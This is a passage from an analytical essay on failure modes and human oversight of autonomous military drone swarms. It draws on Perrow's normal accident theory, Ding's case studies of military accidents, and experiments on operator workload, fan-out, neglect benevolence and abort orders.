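If one drone briefly receives a good satellite signal and calculates its true position, it will disagree with the other nine, and a rule that excludes the odd one out will exclude the only drone that is right. The checks between neighbours that TII proposes would also identify that drone as the faulty one. Designers could add a check on how well the photographs match the ground, but it would miss the error because these photographs match perfectly and only the coordinates are wrong.

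A soldier who had walked that road might notice the mistake at once from the drones' video, because he would recognize the village. People can share a wrong map too, but they also know things from memory and conversation. A swarm usually has no such independent knowledge unless its designers provide some.

### Models that learn

Perrow's argument does not require a human to diagnose failures. If a drone could consider several explanations, look for evidence to choose between them and act on the best one, it would do what Perrow wanted operators to do. The fixed rules described above cannot do this, but many drones now also carry neural networks that learn from examples.

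According to CSIS, the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely used network that finds objects in images. A well-trained network can recognize a truck unlike any in its examples, which is an advance over fixed rules that must describe every shape of truck. But recognizing an unfamiliar truck does not enable the network to work out why the drone ahead has disappeared. Other Russian systems in the report are also narrow. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone, follows moving objects that stand out from their background without identifying them. Another system retrains drones' recognition networks on images from their own flights, so it learns between missions, and engineers remain involved.

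These accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe drones that recognize, track and navigate, but they do not document a swarm working through an unfamiliar failure of its own. The lack of such a case is weak evidence about future swarms, because large AI models on powerful computers can already work through problems that nobody prepared them for. A drone might carry a smaller model, or consult a large one while its radio link lasts.

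Better reasoning could make it harder for drones to act together. If the orange drone concludes that the red drone is behind the smoke, it will wait. The yellow drone has a different view and may conclude that both drones ahead are lost, so it attacks. Each conclusion is reasonable given what that drone's camera recorded, but the two drones now act at cross purposes. They could confer first, which takes time and working radios, or all follow one drone's judgment, which is centralization again. According to the escape argument, drones will act together and can also make sense of trouble. Fixed rules help them act together, but making sense of trouble is easier when they are free to depart from the rules, so a swarm of reasoning drones could face Perrow's dilemma among its own members.

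### Knowledge that was missing before deployment

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines three accidents and one operation that went well. Ding blames the accidents largely on the waterfall model, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence. Soldiers try the product near the end, when changing it is expensive. He cites research on military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety are made while developers are still working out the concept.

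Besides the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, he examines the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's system correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s for displaying the rate of change. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came for a single meeting of a few hours.

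In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The developers of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had designed it without consulting the Navy's own specialists in how people use equipment. The captain did not understand some of the automatic functions and had become used to running the system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. His freedom to depart from normal practice made the accident more likely.

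The fourth case is the airlift from Kabul in August 2021. An Air Force software team called Kessel Run had developed the planning software in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, liaison officers passed on what users needed and the team made several fixes within twelve hours.

If Ding is right, neither centralized nor decentralized authority would supply what was missing, because nobody in the field had it. Neither the captain of the *Vincennes* nor his operators could have produced a better display in the four minutes before he fired. The same could be true of a swarm. A soldier at an early trial, months before an attack, might tell the designers that smoke would break up the queue or that the photographs predate the shelling. Knowing this would be of little use to him during the attack.

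Defenders of normal accident theory have a good reply, which Ding partly concedes. He writes that even users fully involved in development may not anticipate every situation. In the Patriot case, nearby radars following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, which he accepts would have been hard to discover beforehand. On the *Vincennes*, the system may have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Ding argues that developers should have included an alert for this. Perrow would probably answer, as he did about the warnings before Three Mile Island, that the need for it is obvious only afterwards.

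Perrow could also say that his theory never claimed to explain preventable accidents, and that most of Ding's examples are of that kind. That defence is correct but a little too convenient, because it allows any case that seems to contradict the theory to be reclassified. Ding's evidence is also limited. He has one success, and a fault in a planning tool leaves hours for repairs, which an attacking swarm does not have. Ding also warns that constant revision may not suit systems with very high stakes, such as nuclear command.

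The V2U raises a different problem for Ding's remedy. CSIS describes very close contact between soldiers and engineers in the Russian drone industry, and says that Russia keeps revising its use of the V2U despite civilian casualties. Flash guessed that the 30 to 50 flights a day he counted in May 2025 were partly meant to train the drone's recognition software. The V2U is therefore being developed rapidly with feedback from use, but the feedback comes from the army and not from the people in the market place. An army may not complain about harm to others, so its feedback may not lead to changes that reduce that harm.

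### Remedies that need no diagnosis

If neither the drones nor their commander can be relied on to understand a new kind of failure, designers can try to reduce the need for that understanding. The three main ways are to limit what the swarm may do, simplify its behaviour and test the whole swarm before it flies in combat.

Limits on time, area and target type all reduce the damage a confused swarm can do, but a wrong map weakens some more than others. The drones in the example would cross an area limit without detecting it, because they use the same map to find the boundary. A commander who suspects the map is off by 200 metres can move the boundary in by that distance on every side, but this shrinks a square area two kilometres wide to 64 percent of its size. A margin of 500 metres would leave only 25 percent.

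A time limit still works when a drone's map is wrong, and a small battery is even more dependable because it limits the drone whatever its software does. A drone that can fly only five kilometres must come down within a circle of about 79 square kilometres. The battery-powered V2U has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, and a range of 50 kilometres gives a circle a hundred times as large. But a shorter range would force the launch crew closer to the enemy.

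Calibre Defence points out that armoured vehicles and howitzers look distinctive, whereas both armies use civilian cars near the front. A drone restricted to tanks would therefore make fewer mistakes than one allowed to attack any military vehicle, but it would find few targets because both armies mostly keep tanks away from the front line.

Simpler behaviour removes some interactions, as when the jet engine replaced the piston engine, one of Perrow's examples of a system that became more linear. The British Brimstone missile, which is more than twenty years old, can carry out a simple group attack. According to The Straits Times, the first missile in a salvo attacks the most important target, the second the next most important, and so on. The V2U's rule for taking over after a miss adds a dependence between drones, and its benefit is easy to calculate.

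Suppose that three drones attack three targets in turn, and that each attack succeeds 60 percent of the time:

| Plan | Chance of destroying the main target | Expected number of targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One drone per target, no takeover | 60 percent | 1.8 |
| Each drone takes over after a miss | 94 percent | 1.8 |
| Two drones for the main target and one for the next, fixed beforehand | 84 percent | 1.44 |

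The takeover rule concentrates the attack on the main target but does not destroy more targets on average. A planner who sends two drones to that target from the start gets most of that benefit without any drone having to watch another, though the second drone is wasted whenever the first succeeds. For many missions this would be a sensible trade, especially with cheap drones. RUSI similarly argues that pursuing fully autonomous, collectively intelligent swarms misses gains available sooner, such as salvos under one operator in which the drones respond automatically to threats.

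The simplest behaviour is to stop when something seems wrong. TII discusses a proposal for machines that shut themselves down, modelled on the way diseased cells in the body die. But stopping can be dangerous. TII's paper mentions a Tesla that braked suddenly in San Francisco traffic in November 2022 and caused an eight-car pile-up with 18 injuries. An armed drone that shut down over a village would still come down with its warhead, possibly on the village.

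Testing the whole group can reveal interactions that tests of single drones would miss. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* reported in 2018 that developers often wrote swarm programs by trial and error, which makes group tests more necessary. But the results of these tests are easy to overrate. A swarm that has an accident on 1 percent of its missions has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without one. At forty missions a day, that swarm would have an accident every two or three days on average.

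Trials also have to be hard to predict. According to *Machine Failing*, US government auditors criticized tests of the *Vincennes*'s weapon system in a report published three weeks after the shootdown, based on interviews they had done before it. Crews could work out roughly when and from where the test threats would come. People who did not design the swarm should help design its trials, and they should be free to load the wrong coordinates, fill the air with smoke or stop one drone in the middle of the group.

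Such trials still require diagnosis, but engineers can do much of it on a test range, where the process can wait. They can land the drones, read their records and spend a week on a failure they would have had seconds to diagnose in combat. They then have both the knowledge and the authority to change the design.

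## Whether one commander can see the whole swarm and act in time

Perrow's case for centralized authority in tightly coupled systems assumes that those in charge can see the whole system and act before trouble spreads. A swarm's commander may not see the whole swarm, or may act too late. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with people at screens and simulated robots, so their evidence is better on human attention than on combat.

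### Watching a crowd of drones

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people follow a swarm whose size keeps changing. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone disappeared two to four seconds into each clip, and at the end the participant named its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. In practice, software could often report a missing drone, so the researchers used the task only to measure how many moving objects a person can track.

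The 34 participants were recruited online and did not need experience with drones. Sixteen watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. The other eighteen watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to sixteen.

When swarm size changed by two or four drones, accuracy hardly depended on the preceding swarm. When it changed by eight, people were less accurate after every increase and more accurate after every decrease than when the size had stayed the same. The pattern seemed to persist for larger changes.

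The workload ratings had a different pattern. People who had just watched eight drones found ten no harder, and sometimes easier, than people who had just watched ten did. People who had just watched twelve tended to find ten as hard or harder, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. These differences disappeared after jumps of eight or more drones. The researchers think a large jump shocks the operator and removes the effect of the previous clip. This is doubtful, because they had predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, and it moved less. With eighteen participants, they may have missed a small effect.

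A swarm under fire will often lose a drone or two at a time. If the carry-over is real, its operator's workload will stay high for a while even though he has fewer drones to watch. If he had to take over another operator's drones, he would face the sudden increase that hurt accuracy. But Hunt and colleagues tested only monitoring, and they expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems, the parts of the job for which Perrow wanted an overview.

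### How many drones one person can handle

Engineers use a measure called fan-out for the number of robots one person can handle at once:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is the average interval between the times a robot needs attention, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with it. If each drone needs the operator for 10 seconds every 60 seconds, the fan-out is 60/10, or six. Taranta and colleagues give an equivalent formula, (NT + IT)/IT, where IT is the interaction time and NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably on its own. In this example, the neglect time is 50 seconds.

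An operator working at his full fan-out has no spare time, and the formula assumes the drones need him one after another. If his full fan-out is six drones and they need him at random moments, two or more will need him at once about 26 percent of the time. With only three of these drones, the figure is about 7 percent. Both figures are a little too low, because a drone that has to wait adds to the queue. Overlaps would be more common in an attack, since one jammer or cloud of smoke affects several drones together.

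*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study by Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood in which people searched an area with simulated robots. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task. The later crowdsourced experiments support this, since some tasks had no such limit.

Taranta and colleagues point out that giving one order to a whole group reduces interaction time and so raises fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control. If an operator takes ten seconds to give an order to twenty drones, he spends half a second per drone. If the group needs a new order once a minute, he spends a sixth of his time on it, whatever the group's size, and in principle he could direct six such groups.

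But approving targets takes longer as the number of targets grows. An operator who looks at each target for ten seconds needs 200 seconds to review twenty, however few orders he gives. Diagnosing faults also takes longer as their number grows. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and other summaries can reduce an operator's workload by hiding detail, but operators often still need to look at single robots to diagnose what is wrong. Group orders therefore make it much easier to direct a swarm, but not much easier to authorize its attacks or understand its failures.

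### What better displays gain

A good display might help with the individual checks. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built one for a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the room. The operator sees in front of him a miniature model of the area, marked with the drones, their routes and the finished work. He can zoom in on one drone, fly it by hand or give it a new route while the others continue by themselves.

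Six experienced pilots used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones as they inspected buildings, for seven minutes each time. The researchers paused the simulation three times, hid the display and asked about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next, and about the drones themselves, such as how many had stopped and why. A perfect score was 1.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
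|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots kept most of their overview of the mission as the fleet grew, but by ten drones they were much less aware of which drones were in trouble. In Perrow's terms, they could still do much of the centre's job but were losing the information they needed for local diagnosis. One pilot said that with many drones his priority was to keep them all safe, which left him little attention for improving the plan.

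The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, so fifteen drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 each, however well the pilot supervised them. The last row of the table may therefore not be another sign of overload.

Xu and colleagues also estimated the fan-out beforehand from tests with three pilots. A drone needed help every 263 seconds on average, and each intervention took about 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They treat this as an upper limit because radio delays, poor video and higher stakes would lengthen real-world interventions, and they consider five to ten drones more practical. One licensed pilot said five would be comfortable and ten would be pushing it.

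The study is small, and the researchers did not compare their display with any other, so it does not show how much the display helped. Its findings on design are more useful. In an early version, the view centred on the selected drone, turned with it and followed it. This got pilots to the drone faster, but they complained that they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the researchers chose a gentler zoom. Pilots also suggested grouping the drones and reporting only the errors the software could not solve itself. The second idea would save attention, but it relies on the software to recognize which errors it cannot solve.

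### A time budget

Suppose that a commander has a good display and notices a problem as soon as it is visible. A false message is meanwhile spreading through the swarm, and each drone takes 0.1 seconds to pass it to the next. The message crosses 20 neighbours in 2 seconds. The commander's response might look like this, in round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Step | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|
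| Notice that something is wrong | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Understand what it is | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Choose an order and send it | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Order passes along the same 20 neighbours | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |

At 20 metres per second, each drone flies 400 metres in 20 seconds. The figures for the human steps are not pessimistic. Xu and colleagues allowed about 5 seconds for a pilot to take in the situation before taking over a drone. Flying it out of trouble then took 33 seconds on average, and giving a drone a new route took 51 seconds.

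The damage the false message does in 20 seconds depends on how the drones use it. If the message is "the drone ahead is lost, take over its target", each drone accepts it whole and acts on it, so the commander is 18 seconds too late. If the message is a position that the drones average with their own, as in consensus, the error reaches the twentieth neighbour in 2 seconds but affects it only slowly. With the simple consensus method, a correction factor of one third and the faulty drone at one end of the line, the drone next to it takes on more than three quarters of the error within 2 seconds. The twentieth neighbour takes on only about 15 percent in 20 seconds and needs about 48 seconds to take on half, so a commander could still save the drones at the far end.

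Designers can give the commander more time by adding slack. Suppose each drone holds a takeover message for five seconds before passing it on, but passes on the commander's orders at once. A false message would reach only the first four drones before his order overtook it, and the other sixteen would never receive it. But a genuine takeover message would then need 97 seconds to cross the swarm instead of 2, which would make the coordination too slow to be useful in many attacks.

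During a swarm's fastest failures, the commander has no time to step in and can influence the swarm only through the rules he approved beforehand.

### When a quick order does harm

Even when a commander could give the next order sooner, a swarm sometimes performs better if it is left alone for a while first. Researchers call this effect "neglect benevolence".

A commander can sometimes get a swarm into a new formation sooner by delaying his order. For example, drones flying 30 metres apart have just received orders to move to 10 metres apart, and the difference between their actual spacing and their target shrinks by about 63 percent every ten seconds. The commander then decides he wants 15 metres. If he sends the new order at once, the drones take about 27 seconds to come within a metre of that spacing, because they slow down as they approach their target. If he waits, the drones reach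 15 metres under the old order in about 14 seconds, and he can send the new order as they get there. Waiting helps only because the new target lies on the way to the old one, so he would lose time by waiting if he wanted 40 metres.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested the idea with 21 people, who steered forty simulated robots towards hidden targets. Every robot misread each new heading by a random amount, so each order caused some disagreement, which the robots took several rounds to settle by averaging their headings with their neighbours'. In one condition, messages took ten seconds in each direction. Another had the same delay, but the display predicted where each robot would be when the next order took effect.

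| Average result | No delay | Ten-second delay each way | Same delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (λ₂) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

People who received delayed information about their swarms gave fewer orders, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues count this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But without a predictive display, the delay also led people to find fewer targets. The display made up about two thirds of that loss. This is better evidence for the value of a display than the headset study, because the same people worked both with the prediction and without it.

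Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to send an order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and do better when the display shows how close the robots are to agreement. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests that software could estimate this from the time since the last order, how well the swarm is holding together, and how accurately it keeps its direction.

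An operator who influences a swarm too strongly can do as much harm as one who acts at the wrong time. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that choose the best of several sites, as honeybees choose a nest. An operator could use a beacon to attract them to a place. A weak beacon affected only robots that were already exploring nearby, while a strong one also sent out robots waiting at the base and made them ignore other sites. The researchers then put traps around the best site and simulated an operator who knew about the site but not the traps. The swarm lost at most 21 percent of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80 percent with the strong one.

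The strong beacon met the requirement for central authority in Perrow's first premise, since the whole swarm followed the operator at once. It failed because the operator had an incomplete picture. Ashcraft and colleagues note that adding a human operator centralizes a swarm to some extent and may weaken the robots' independence, which is usually the source of the swarm's robustness. They propose that the operator's influence should rise and fall with feedback from the swarm, but say they do not yet know how best to adjust it.

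Software that steers a swarm can also intervene too much. *Controlling the Swarm* (2026) simulated swarms in which a few leader robots steered the rest and no human gave orders. A controller that stopped correcting once the swarm was moving the right way reached its goal in 57 of 60 runs. The results suggest that constant correction is not always better when messages arrive late, though the researchers call their evidence on reliability suggestive, not conclusive.

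### Temporary leaders

A swarm can also change its own degree of centralization during a mission. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, compared three ways of controlling 25 simulated robots that watched for events in a square 100 metres wide:

- Decentralized: each robot wandered, went to any event it detected and reported it to the operator itself.
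- Hierarchical: a robot that detected two events at once stopped and became a leader. Robots that came near joined its team, and the leader reported for all of them.
- Hybrid: a robot became a leader only if it detected three events at once, and otherwise acted alone.

The abstract credits the hybrid with a 19.2 percent improvement over a centralized system and 23.1 percent fewer messages to the operator. The detailed results give different figures:

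| Method | Median time before a robot reached an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 42.1 seconds | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds | 3.9 |

On these figures, 19.2 percent is the hierarchical method's gain over the decentralized one. The hybrid's waiting time was 22 percent shorter than the hierarchical method's and 37 percent shorter than the decentralized method's. The hybrid also sent 13 percent fewer messages than the hierarchical method and 61 percent fewer than the decentralized one. The 23.1 percent figure matches none of these comparisons, so the detailed results are better to rely on.

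The hybrid did best because it did not centralize too soon. In the hierarchical version, leaders settled after weak evidence, often away from where most events happened, and then corrected their position slowly. The hybrid also benefited from a rule that each leader move its least useful team member to a better place once a minute. Without this rule, its median wait rose from 26.4 to 45.9 seconds. A swarm of 100 took about six times as long as a swarm of 25 to form stable teams.

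No person took part, and the researchers used the number of messages to estimate an operator's workload. Even 3.9 messages a second is more than anyone could read, so a real operator would depend on a display to summarize them. Fewer messages might also mean that a leader had left out the one unusual report that would have warned the operator.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that a swarm can gain by switching between forms of control, and that it can help to wait for more information before switching. Both findings probably also apply to an unarmed search by military drones. The experiment is much weaker evidence about an attack, because the simulated events stayed in place until the robots had dealt with them, the robots ignored the risk of collision, and nobody tried to deceive them. An enemy could place three decoys close together to make a leader form there, then destroy that leader.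 Kelly and colleagues also leave limited communications to later work.

The experiment also concerns control rather than authority. Its leaders were robots that pooled reports and moved their team members, and no human commander gained or gave up any power to decide.

### Orders that only stop the swarm

The simplest way to speed up a commander's response is to give him less to decide. Sailors on an aircraft carrier may halt flight operations without asking permission, and a swarm's operator could have a similar order that only breaks off the attack. He would not need to understand the failure or choose among responses. In the time budget, it would take 5 seconds for him to notice the failure, then perhaps 1 to press a button and 2 for the order to cross the swarm, for a total of 8 seconds instead of 20. That is still too slow for the takeover message but fast enough to save much of a swarm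 that averages a false position.

As on a carrier, several people could hold this power, such as the other members of a drone crew or soldiers near the target. But most of them would need a view of the swarm to notice trouble, and each might leave it to someone else to act, as members of the AWACS crew over Iraq did.

Wrong stops are the main drawback. Suppose something is seriously wrong on one mission in a hundred. A careful operator stops nine out of ten of those, but also stops one in twenty sound missions. In a thousand missions he stops 9 bad ones and about 50 good ones. A wrong stop usually does little harm on a carrier, but if each one lets a target escape, a swarm operator's superiors may press him to use the button less, and he will then also stop fewer bad missions.

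An order to stop works only if the drones have a safe fallback and the order reaches them before they release their weapons. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drones follow their lost-link rule instead. Abort-only orders can prevent harm but cannot rescue a mission. Within those limits, they are the best-supported remedy because they require the least knowledge from the commander and have worked on aircraft carriers.

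### Authority that shifts with the situation

A more ambitious remedy would shift authority between the operator and the software as conditions change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review written for a Dutch project on swarms for soldiers and rescue workers, describes research on systems that estimate an operator's mental state from brain activity, heart rate or eye movements. When the operator seems overloaded, the software takes over some of their tasks.

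On the carriers, authority also shifts with the tempo, but everyone knows who would decide if the informal process failed. Longo warns that an operator may not understand why the software has taken over a task or which measurement triggered the change. The operator may then rely on the software too much or be unable to step in. In one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the operator had lost track of his battery's mode.

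Software that takes over decisions when an operator is overloaded would be most likely to do so when something unfamiliar is happening, which is when local diagnosis matters most. Longo adds that operators who seldom face hard cases lose the judgment they need for them, even though they remain legally responsible.

Handing tasks back to the operator could be as difficult as taking them away. If the software managed a twenty-drone attack and then returned control because it could not handle it, the operator would suddenly face a situation he had not been following. Hunt and colleagues found that people doing a far easier task made more mistakes after the number of drones suddenly rose by eight.

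Some of the pilots who used the headset display shifted authority themselves. They intervened often with five drones and relied more on the automatic functions with fifteen. This way of shifting authority is more promising, because the pilot knows when he has given up a decision. Designers would still have to settle beforehand which decisions he must keep. In an armed swarm, those would have to include authorizing each attack, which accounts for much of his workload.

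### Stopping points set in advance

Besides limiting a swarm's area and time, designers can build stopping points into the mission, where the swarm waits until someone approves the next step. Xu and colleagues used stopping points for individual simulated drones. When the possible error in a drone's position exceeded one metre, the drone halted and waited for the pilot.

A pause loosens the coupling for as long as the drones can safely circle, and it gives the commander time to understand what is happening, which the other two remedies do not. But individual pauses do not suit a large group. If jamming disturbed the navigation of twenty drones at once, and the commander spent on each the 38 seconds that Xu and colleagues allowed for taking in the situation and flying a drone clear, the last drone would wait more than twelve minutes. The enemy could also trigger pauses deliberately, because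 drones circling in one place are easier to shoot down.

The most useful stopping point is probably between search and attack. An armed swarm is loosely coupled while it searches and becomes tightly coupled once it attacks, so this is the last moment when a delay does little harm. Longo supports a related hard stop to prevent a change of purpose, so that a system for finding casualties, for example, does not quietly become one for surveillance or targeting. A military version would keep drones sent to search from attacking until someone separately decided to arm them.

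### Seeing, contesting and overriding

All these remedies depend on what the person in charge can do with his authority. Longo argues that people must be able to understand what a system does, contest it and answer for it, so putting a human in the loop is not enough. They need control over the mission's purpose and limits, over classifications with moral consequences such as "civilian" or "threat", and over when the system must refer a decision upwards. They must also be able to intervene where feasible and review what happened, but they do not have to direct every drone.

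The operator's screen matters a great deal on this account, because software has already filtered, combined and ranked what appears on it. Longo recommends that displays show conflicting data and uncertainty instead of merging them into one score or colour. This would help a commander judge a target that software has marked, but it would also give him more to look at when he has least time. One of the six headset pilots had already switched off a layer of data to reduce clutter. Longo asks designers to balance completeness against mental load, but his work is a literature review, mostly on disaster response, and does not test where that balance lies.

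Contesting a decision takes longer than stopping it. An operator who doubts that a marked vehicle is military might want to view it from another side with a second drone or check with troops nearby. He has time for this at a stopping point, but during the final approach he can only override, if the link still works. The qualifier "where that is feasible" therefore excludes some of the most dangerous moments, and for those the classification has to be sound before the attack starts.

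Longo also wants systems to record the reasons available to an operator at the time, as well as the outcome. If an operator can only press "approve" or "refuse", the log won't show whether he doubted the target or was busy with another drone. His superiors would then have no way to learn that the software's marking was at fault, and the next operator would see the same mark.
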